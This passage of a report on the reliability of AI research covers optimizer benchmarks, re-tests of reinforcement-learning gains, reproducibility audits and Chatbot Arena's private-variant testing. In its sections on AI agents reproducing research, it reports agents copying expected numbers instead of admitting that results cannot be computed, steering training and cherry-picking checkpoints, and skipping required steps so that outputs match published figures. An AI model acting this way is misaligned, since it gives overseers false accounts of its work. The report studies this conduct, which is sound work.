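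Developers then usually fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and it is unclear whether Muon keeps its lead after this step. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data AdamW performs better after fine-tuning, and that larger models reach this point with less data per parameter. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports a different outcome for a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. With Muon used in both stages, the model scored 33.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 27.8% for AdamW, and Muon also led on the other three benchmarks.

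As Muon becomes the standard, it may in turn gain an unfair advantage over newer optimizers. The Modded-NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible, and contestants have extensively tuned its recipe around Muon. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) points out that a new optimizer is therefore hard to assess against the later records unless its inventors tune just as extensively. A modest result for a new method in such a setting is weak evidence of how good the method could be.

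### AlgoPerf, a contest with a fixed tuning budget

Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer until it stopped improving. Someone who can run only a handful of trials may care more about what an optimizer achieves within them. The AlgoPerf competition was designed to test this, and Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reported its first results in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. Ten teams submitted 18 training algorithms, and the organisers ran them on the same hardware. The score depended on how quickly each algorithm reached a set level of performance on eight tasks, such as recognising speech, translating text and predicting clicks on advertisements.

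Entrants could compete under external tuning or self-tuning rules. Under external tuning, they submitted one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers drew five settings from the range, ran each one and counted only the fastest. They did this five times with different seeds and took the median, so that one lucky run could not decide the result. Under self-tuning, nobody could adjust anything between tasks, and any time an algorithm spent searching for settings counted as training time.

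Distributed Shampoo, a matrix method like Muon and Soap, won under external tuning. It trained about 28% faster on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline. This is strong evidence of a real improvement, because the rules limited tuning for every entry and the measured time included the extra matrix calculations. Four other entries also beat the baseline. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks and won mainly by doing well on nearly all of them. On translation, it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry.

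The self-tuning winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, was about 8% faster than its baseline, and no other self-tuning entry beat the baseline. A gain this small is harder to interpret because the organisers had to support two programming frameworks, PyTorch and JAX, which could run the same task at different speeds. Before the organisers optimised the code, a task could run up to 60% slower in one framework than in the other. Afterwards, the differences were mostly within 12%, and neither framework was clearly faster overall.

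*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, autumn 2026) reports new results for 13 entries under the self-tuning rules. The tests now use newer hardware and cover nine tasks, including one with a language model. An improved version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.57, where 1 would mean the fastest on every task.

An entry labelled AdEMAMix came second, with a score of 0.52. This optimizer adds a second, much slower running average of the gradients to AdamW and phases it in gradually. The entrant set the phase-in to take 500,000 steps, but the tasks were planned to last only about 8,000 to 113,000. The slow average therefore never had much influence, and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, so anyone who read only the ranking would have wrongly credited the result to AdEMAMix. Another entry that used the slow average as intended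 came twelfth, with 0.25.

Muon came sixth, with a score of 0.42, but most of the doubts about how tuning affected the ranking concern it. The organisers tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers on all nine tasks and gave higher scores for faster training. With the best setting for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51, but with a single setting for all nine tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. Muon is therefore the better choice for someone who can tune for each task, while NAdamW might be slightly better for someone who needs one default. The per-task scores are probably too high for both optimizers, because the best of 100 runs is partly due to luck.

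The settings also explained much of the difference between two rival Muon entries. The organisers ran the better entry's software with the worse entry's settings, then changed only the settings, and the score rose from 0.31 to 0.42. A re-test with the weaker settings would have underrated Muon.

The same danger arises when a re-test relies on the settings that a method's inventors recommend. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) examined optimizers meant to set the learning rate automatically. With the default settings from the literature, these optimizers did poorly on the AlgoPerf tasks. The researchers then searched for settings that worked well across all the tasks, and did the same for NAdamW. The best of the new methods improved greatly but still finished slightly behind NAdamW.

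### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that earn a reward, usually for being correct. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many groups published variants of this training and reported large gains in mathematics. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) scored these groups' released models again under the same conditions.

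A popular benchmark was the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. It has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model's score varies from one run to the next. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters, which many groups used as their starting point, averaged 28.7% over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten runs would on average be about seven points above the mean, without any further training.

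Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one model's score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Another model scored between 19.3% and 23.0% in repeated evaluations on the same cluster with the same software.

For the re-test they used the same software and type of hardware throughout, and gave each model suitable settings for generating answers. They ran ten seeds on each of the three smallest benchmarks and three seeds on three larger ones. On AIME 2024, four models that had started from the small model above all scored lower than their developers had reported:

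| Model | Reported score | Re-tested score | Gain over the starting model's 28.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 1.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 8.3 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 | 7.6 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 | 3.3 |

The researchers then compared each trained model with its starting point question by question, testing for improvement at the 1% significance level. Of the twelve models trained by reinforcement learning from this starting point, six did not improve significantly on any of the six benchmarks. Two of those six, both called L1, were trained for shorter answers, not higher accuracy. Four models improved significantly on one to three benchmarks, and one improved on four. Nemotron-RR improved significantly on all six, scoring 48.3% on AIME 2024 compared with 28.7% for the starting point.

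The methods may still work even though the retests found no significant gains. On AIME 2024, for example, STILL-3 scored six points above the model it was trained from, but the difference was not significant because 30 questions are too few to detect a gain of that size reliably. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 seeds for small benchmarks but used ten to save computing. They also did not repeat the training, and in most cases scored only one trained model per method, so their results cannot show how well a method works on average across training runs.

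Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a model not yet trained to imitate worked solutions. Three published methods raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 500 problems of MATH500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, all highly significant gains. The model's developers, however, had reached 82.9% with their standard fine-tuned version. On AIME 2025, a newer contest, the same three methods produced scores between 7.8% and 10.7%, compared with 8.7% for the base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older benchmarks, although a test with 30 hard questions could also miss a modest gain.

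In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning approaches gave only modest improvements. By October, after better methods had appeared, the researchers had added newer models, including Nemotron-RR, and limited the statement to most approaches. A re-test covers only the methods available at the time, and the early failures did not predict what later versions could do.

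Even with careful scoring, a benchmark may fail to show which method is better. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on a benchmark's practice questions scored nearly as well as models trained directly on its test questions. They concluded that such benchmarks can no longer reliably distinguish better methods from worse ones.

### Baselines that scored too low

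A developer can also exaggerate a gain by reporting too low a score for the starting model. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting models' scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared them with scores from official releases or from the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In several cases the trained model scored below the starting model's correct score.

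Their best-known example is the paper *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points when answers were rewarded at random, 16.4 points when they were rewarded only for having the right format, and 28.8 points when they were rewarded for being correct. The paper put the starting score at about 49%, but the re-test found 64.3%. If the scores after training are right, the higher baseline cuts the gains to about 6 points for random rewards, about 1 point for format rewards, and about 13.5 points for correct rewards.

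Chandak and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent learning consisted of adapting to the test's answer format and length limit. A model loses marks if the grading program can't find its answer or if it reaches the length limit before finishing. Training can fix these problems, but so can a better prompt or a higher limit. They therefore doubt that the gains show better reasoning.

A reader who checked the *Spurious Rewards* figures raised two objections in the comments. The first was that the score of 49% before training might be right, since Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4%. Chandak and colleagues replied that the developers' figure was for a larger set of problems, and that two other papers had found about 64% on MATH500. The second, stronger objection was that Chandak and colleagues had corrected the score before training but not the score after it. A better evaluation might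 have raised both by the same 15 points, leaving the gain unchanged.

Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should score both models the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' developers had not released the trained models. The reader concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false. Chandak and colleagues had described the errors as accidental, blamed the pressure to publish quickly, and asked developers to release their trained models along with the individual answers behind each score.

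## Attempts to reproduce published AI findings

Outsiders could not settle the dispute over *Spurious Rewards* without the trained models. How much others can check depends on what researchers release with a paper. Others can rerun an experiment if they have its code and data, but if they have only the paper, they have to rebuild the method from its description. They can also test the same claim on models or data that the original study did not use.

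The meaning of a failed reproduction depends on what was attempted. If someone reruns a published optimizer's code with the original seeds and gets a lower score than the paper reported, that isn't much evidence about whether the optimizer works, because the authors may have released a different version of the code, a software library may have changed, or someone may have copied a number wrongly. If someone reimplements the optimizer from the paper and it fails, the new code may have a bug, the paper may omit an important detail, or the original gain may have been luck. If the optimizer works on the original model but not on a newer one, the published result may be correct but narrower than the authors thought.

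### Audits by hand

Edward Raff spent years rebuilding machine-learning methods from their papers without using the authors' code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he reported his attempts to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm most of its claims with his own code, and 162 papers (63.5%) met this standard.

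When Raff contacted a paper's authors for help, he reproduced 85% of the papers if they replied and 4% if they did not. Missing details therefore probably explain many of his failures, although authors who knew that a result was fragile may also have been less likely to reply. Raff chose papers that interested him, so his success rate is not an estimate for the whole field.

*State of the Art: Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018) examined 400 papers from two leading AI conferences for the information needed to repeat the work, such as data, code and settings, but did not rerun any experiments. On average, the papers documented 20 to 30% of the items, and none documented all of them.

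Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025). They dropped eight because the data or hardware was practically impossible to get. Of the other 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data. That difference is large, although the groups are small and researchers who share code may also be more careful in other ways. Badly documented code was nearly as useful as well-documented code.

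In language processing, Belz, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) collected 513 pairs of original and reproduced scores for *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*. Only 14% of the pairs matched exactly. This looks far worse than Raff's result mainly because a difference of even a tenth of a point counts as a mismatch, while Raff would have accepted it. The direction of the differences is more informative, because the new score was lower than the original more often than it was higher, as one would expect if authors tend to publish their luckier runs.

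Experiments in which people rate a system's output are even harder to repeat. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues estimated that other researchers could repeat 5% of them from public information, and about 20% with the authors' help.

A method can also pass such an audit without improving on earlier methods. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, but simple older methods, properly tuned, often beat six of those seven. The published scores were right, but the baselines were too weak, as in many of the optimizer papers.

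### How long findings about language models last

These audits checked whether a result was correct for the system originally tested. Readers of language model research usually want to know whether a result holds for the models people use now. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford University study published in November 2026, tested this for 50 widely cited findings. The original papers dated from late 2022 to late 2025, and most described a weakness or bias.

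For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same set-up on 20 models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. They divided the strength of the effect in these models by its strength in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means that the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means that it has disappeared. They then fitted a trend line of this ratio against the models' release dates and called the finding expired if the line's value for 30 September 2026 was 0.2 or less.

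One of the findings came from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. The finding counts as expired once the trend line falls to 11% fake citations. Newer models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some models still did. Because expiry depends on the trend, a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in individual models.

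| Verdict for September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing questions that need two facts, inventing names of software packages, some social biases |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own output when judging, praising what the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

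Queen and Zou's main conclusion is that most of the findings no longer held or were much weaker within 15 months of publication. Findings took longer to expire outright. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), written for the Russian magazine TechInsider, Gubailovsky reports that expired effects lasted about 16 months on average, and that about 60% of the described flaws were still noticeable in new models two years after publication. The shortest-lived effect, reasoning too long about simple arithmetic, disappeared after a month and a half, while a tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) overstates the study's results in summarising them as showing that most claims fail after a few months.

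The 50 findings are not a random sample. Developers are more likely to fix a weakness that many people cite, and the finding no longer holds after the fix. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist, told Axios in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". Less famous weaknesses may last longer. The study covers findings about how models behave, so its rates don't apply to claims that a training method works.

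### Wrong when published, or overtaken since

An expired finding may have been correct when it was published. The four verdicts record how much of an effect remains, not whether the original paper measured it properly. For some findings, Queen and Zou's trend lines help show whether the original result was right. If an effect is near its published strength in the models of mid-2024 and fades in later ones, the finding was probably right. If the effect is already absent from the oldest models in the panel, developers may have fixed the problem before July 2024, or it may never have existed. Walters and Wilder tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, well before the period the panel covers.

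Selective reporting can also make a finding count as weakened when no model has changed. Suppose a team tried many prompts, published the one with the most striking result, and so reported an effect twice its true size. Repeating the test on the same model would then give a ratio of about 0.5. Some of the 17 weakened findings may be of this kind. The 11 that persisted or strengthened are much less likely to have been flukes, since the effect appeared again in models that did not exist when the papers came out.

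The direct way to tell an error from obsolescence is to repeat the test on the original model, but companies withdraw old models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in its own study could no longer be queried in August 2026. Once a company withdraws a model whose weights (parameters) were never public, nobody outside the company can repeat the test exactly.

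Some findings are already out of date when published. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 records and estimated how old the tested models were at publication. The newest model in a December 2025 preprint about finance exams was about 21 days old. A February 2026 journal article on learning assistants for engineering students used GPT-4o, which was about 634 days old.

A study of an old model can be accurate about that model, but its authors err if they generalise the result to AI as a whole. Turner's example is a PLOS One paper of April 2026, which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain biology questions but tested only GPT-4o. A rerun on GPT-4o might confirm every number even though a test on current models might contradict the conclusion. Turner had no complaint about the design and noted that the paper acknowledged the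 limitation.

### Reproduction by AI agents

Audits by hand are slow, which is one reason they cover only tens or hundreds of papers. AI agents can now do much of the work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) on 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agents received the original code and data and had to produce 221 specific results. The researchers had already obtained identical results for 211 of these in three runs by hand. The other ten were impossible to produce because data or code was missing, and the agents were supposed to recognise this.

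Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every result right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Codex often failed because of practical obstacles, such as missing software packages or file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. Memorization of the published papers probably did not explain the scores, because both agents did about as well on papers published after their training data ended. Agents have improved quickly since 2024, when the best one scored only 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an earlier test of this skill.

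The 93.4% figure measures the agent's ability, not the reliability of social science, because the researchers had excluded results that would not reproduce. The ten impossible tasks better indicate how an agent would treat a faulty paper. Without the paper, both agents recognised all ten as impossible. With the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the text instead of reporting that they could not compute it. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes to the instructions could lead the agents to search for an analysis that matched the published result.

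Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, set a harder task, in which the agent starts from the paper instead of the authors' code. They took 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science, published between 1990 and 2026, and removed one results figure at a time to create 310 tasks, called Replica. The agent has one hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor to run an experiment that recreates the missing figure. Few modern experiments fit within those limits, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the claim.

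A language model then scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria: how closely the figure matches the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the agent tested what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it behaved honestly. Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs Codex as a tool. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the 68 scientific tasks, which it had not seen. On the unseen tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

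These percentages compare agents with one another. They don't show what share of the 310 figures any agent reproduced, because the scoring has no pass mark. The judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.30. The researchers chose these tasks because two versions of the judge disagreed on them, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks.

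Some attempts reproduced a paper's figure but not its finding, so anyone who looked only at the figure would have counted the paper as confirmed. To reproduce a 2002 experiment in which a neural network learned to generate regular pulses, Codex added training goals that steered its network towards the expected behaviour, then picked a saved version that happened to show the right result. Another task required showing that a system could improve itself by searching through variations of its own code, but the competing agent skipped the search and wrote the improved version by hand.

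Two of Replica's five scoring criteria reward agreement with the published figure and claim, so an agent that ran a sound experiment and got a different answer would lose points on both. Training with this kind of scoring may make agents good at reproducing sound work without making them any better at exposing flawed research.

### What authors can still hide

Leading economics journals have long required authors to publish their code and data, which makes economics a good field for testing automated reproduction. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran a language model on 4,452 code and data packages from five journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies with the published numbers in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A single discrepancy is enough for an article to count, so the 78% is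 not the share of articles with wrong conclusions.

Their program can also reveal weaknesses that the authors never mentioned. It tested 1,908 articles by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of them, dropping a single unit, such as one person or firm, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. When authors have to share their data, others can detect this fragility.

Sometimes the published data are enough to overturn a conclusion. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions* reports an audit of seven claims and assumptions from the researchers' own work on how consistently language models describe a prompt's structure. Only one remained strongly supported, and the researchers found every failure without collecting new data.

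AI research has no equally general requirement, so authors who fear a check can withhold their code. The results of Gundersen and colleagues suggest that this makes checking harder, since reproduction succeeded far less often when authors shared only data than when they also shared code. A company can also withhold the model. Easier checking will therefore expose more errors among authors who already share their work than among those who don't, unless journals and conferences require sharing for publication.

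The same agents also make selective reporting easier. An author can have an agent try a hundred analyses overnight, then publish working code for only the best one, so rerunning the code won't reveal the others.

A successful reproduction should raise confidence in a finding only if it could have failed. If a team releases the code and seed of its luckiest run, a rerun on the same hardware and software should give the same score even if the method doesn't work, so it is no evidence for the method. Running both the method and its baseline with new seeds does test the finding. In the earlier example, where teams secretly tried each idea five times, 33% of reported wins were true. If an independent team tested each of those wins once, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 89% of the wins that passed would be true.

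Repeating a reported experiment with new random seeds cannot reveal results that the paper left out. If *ParetoRSI-Gym* had reported the gain on coding but not the loss on mathematics, others could have confirmed the gain with any number of seeds and would have had no reason to suspect the loss.

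## Counts of published claims and audits of leaderboards

Even when the missing results are out of reach, outsiders can count those that a field has published and ask how so many of them came to be positive. The published share depends on the missing studies as follows:

odds of a positive result in print = odds in all completed studies × (publication rate of positive results / publication rate of negative results).

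Suppose that 93% of the published papers on a topic report a success (odds of about 13 to 1). If successes were three times as likely to be published as other results, as Franco and colleagues found in the social sciences, then about 82% of all completed studies succeeded. If they were fifty times as likely, only about 21% did. The published papers would look the same in both cases, so estimating the true success rate from a count requires other evidence, such as re-tests of the published successes.

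### Machine learning for fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, combined a count of published claims with re-tests. They studied neural networks that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as a fluid's pressure and speed vary in space and time. Engineers can rarely solve these equations exactly, so they approximate the solutions with standard numerical methods, usually on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A trained network might produce an accurate enough answer in less time.

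McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning on a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 they found, 76 (93%) claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

They then checked the 76 winners against two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often generate training data with a standard solver on a fine grid, then time the trained network against that same fine-grid solver. If the solver takes 100 seconds and the network takes one second with a 2% error, the network is 100 times faster. But on a coarser grid, the solver might also make a 2% error and finish in half a second, which is twice as fast as the network. McGreivy and Hakim note that without this rule, a method could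 even appear far faster than itself, since the same solver takes less time on a coarser grid.

The second rule is to choose an efficient standard method as the baseline, since a good method can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one. One article used a program for two-dimensional problems as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem. Three others compared against a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in the results or appendix.

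Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed, and two were doubtful. The verdicts depend on the judgement of two specialists in simulation, but the specialists explained each verdict and counted a rule as satisfied when they were unsure. The articles that passed tended to claim smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. The new baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the old one in nine cases, and it beat the neural network in seven of the ten. One widely cited network, reported to be up to a thousand times faster than a standard solver, was still seven times faster than the stronger baseline. Another with the same reported gain was ten times slower. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited articles on fairly simple problems, so the remaining claims would not necessarily fail at the same rate.

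The weak baselines make the 93% harder to interpret as a sign of hidden failures. Most experiments will beat a weak baseline, so a field could reach 93% with few negative results left unpublished.

### Did researchers leave out slower results?

To look for evidence of missing results, McGreivy and Hakim examined physics-informed neural networks, a related technique they had excluded from the main count. Such a network learns a solution by adjusting itself until the solution satisfies the equation. Specialists already knew that these networks are much slower than standard methods on the kind of problem in the review. McGreivy and Hakim therefore assumed that researchers who used the networks expected them to be slower, and checked how often those researchers said so in a random sample of 60 articles.

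Five of the 60 (8%) compared speed with standard methods in the abstract, and seven (12%) did so anywhere in the article. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform those methods, 61 (80%) put the comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that researchers nearly always highlight a favourable speed comparison and rarely report an unfavourable one.

The selection method explains part of the contrast between the two groups. The group of 76 included only articles that compared speeds, not accuracy alone, whereas the group of 60 had no such requirement. The low 12% figure is still informative, although some researchers may have left out speed because their readers already knew the answer. Others may have cared more about a different use, such as estimating unknown quantities from measurements, where these networks have had some success.

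Reading the articles closely gave more direct evidence. Some reported running times for only some equations, and some highlighted only the equation on which their method did best. A few of the successful methods did worse when other researchers tried them on new equations or with different parameters. McGreivy and Hakim describe all this as evidence of biased reporting but not proof of it.

They also took a broader random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, none mentioned only negative ones, and 12 mentioned both. Boulesteix and colleagues had found the same pattern in their survey of new computational methods.

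### Honest reasons for so many successes

Researchers choose ideas they expect to work and drop the weak ones after a quick trial. They also keep changing a method until it works, then write one paper about the final version. Readers lose little by not seeing the failed versions if the final one is tested fairly on fresh data. Counts of papers that propose new methods also include few failures, because a team whose method failed usually has nothing to propose.

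These reasons can explain a high share of positive papers, but they don't justify a weak baseline or a missing running time. Counts are therefore more useful when they record how researchers made each comparison as well as which method performed better.

In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of AI systems that route their inputs, meaning that the systems choose which model, part of a model or agent handles each input. Of these studies, 81% were from 2025 or 2026. The researchers used language models to help extract the data and checked samples by hand. They judged 38% of the comparisons they assessed to be at high risk of bias, because of unfair baselines, missing outcomes or a failure to show that the routing itself caused the gain. Only 25% of the empirical papers reported how much results varied between random seeds.

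"Hard" routing sends an input to one or a few components, while "soft" routing blends the outputs of several. Among studies that reported whether quality improved, 68% of those on hard routing and 86% of those on soft routing claimed an improvement. Both shares are below the 93% for fluid equations, but many routing systems aim to save computing rather than raise quality, so a study can succeed without a quality gain.

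Selective reporting could explain the pattern of omissions. Soft routing tends to use more computing, and 47% of the studies on it gave no result for computing, compared with 19% of those on hard routing. Of the soft-routing studies that did report it, 43% claimed a saving. If the studies that didn't report it had found no savings, the share across all soft-routing studies would be 22%. Mai and colleagues warn that all such percentages overstate the benefits, since researchers choose their own baselines and are more likely to report good results.

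Other auditors have asked whether published gains are large enough to detect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined 227 papers that compared AI systems by having a language model judge their answers, and extracted 60 numerical improvements. Of these, 17 were on MT-Bench, a benchmark with 80 questions. None of the 17 exceeded the study's measurement of MT-Bench's noise floor, the smallest difference that the benchmark can reliably detect. Some of the 17 methods may still be better than their baselines, but these scores are too imprecise to show it. The other 43 gains were on benchmarks whose noise floors the study had not measured.

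### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Companies announce most new models in blog posts and press releases, where they choose which scores to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack and colleagues (2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. With so many to choose from, a company can usually find some on which its model does well. A leaderboard that someone else runs should make such selection harder.

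Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, became the best known of these leaderboards. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The organisers, LMArena, convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also used to rank players in sports and games. On the Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

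Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

The program calculates the scores that best fit all the votes. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be ranked even if they were never compared directly. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests against the lower-scored model, and one with a 17-point lead should win about 52%.

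The method assumes that the votes for each model are a fair sample of how it performs. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that private testing broke this assumption. A company could enter several unnamed variants of a model at once, see how each scored, and release only the best, leaving the other scores off the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models to their developers. They found 27 variants from Meta, all tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The team found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

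Meta had 27 chances, one for each variant, but that count does not show how much it gained from them. Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores, so they used a simulation and a small experiment on the live site to estimate the possible gain.

### How much private testing could add to a score

The simulation generated variants with an average score of 1200, simulated votes for them and recorded the highest resulting score. The paper estimates the gain at about 100 points from ten variants but about 50 from twenty. These estimates can't both describe the same simulation, because twenty variants should produce a larger gain than ten.

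LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on the spread of the variants' scores, and that the researchers picked this spread arbitrarily. The formula for the best of N runs supports the objection, since a gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires a standard deviation of about 27, and a gain of 100 points from ten requires about 65. The simulation shows that picking the best variant raises the score, but the size of the simulated gain is little evidence of the size of the gain on the Arena.

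In a more informative live experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. Selection works because of those margins of error. A company that published only the higher score would have moved up four places by luck, with a score 8.5 points above the average of the two.

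Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. Their margins of error overlapped slightly, and some of the 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

The two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which can be used to estimate roughly how much a company would gain by testing more variants. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation due to luck was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead implies a win rate of only 53%, but it could move a model past several competitors on a crowded leaderboard. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible, because a score based on more votes varies less by chance.

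LMArena also argued that private testing benefits users by helping companies find and release their best model. It added that the inflation soon disappears, because people keep voting after the release and the new votes play no part in the selection. Both arguments are reasonable, but a model gets much of its publicity in its first days, when its score still depends heavily on votes cast before the release.

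LMArena planned to label a model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested ten variants would not get the label, even though the best score among ten identical models is, by chance, an average of 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules that would require LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for instance to three. LMArena defended its practice of publishing results only for models that the public can use.

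The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. It promised that a future version of its policy would say explicitly that everyone may test several variants.

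Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' requests, which it can use for training, and fresh votes would not remove that advantage. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 requests and a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with the Arena's.

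### Different scores for the same model

A company can also choose among several correct scores for a single model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. Its developer, ARC Prize, tests models with two versions of the harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model selects. The version adapted to the model's provider also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

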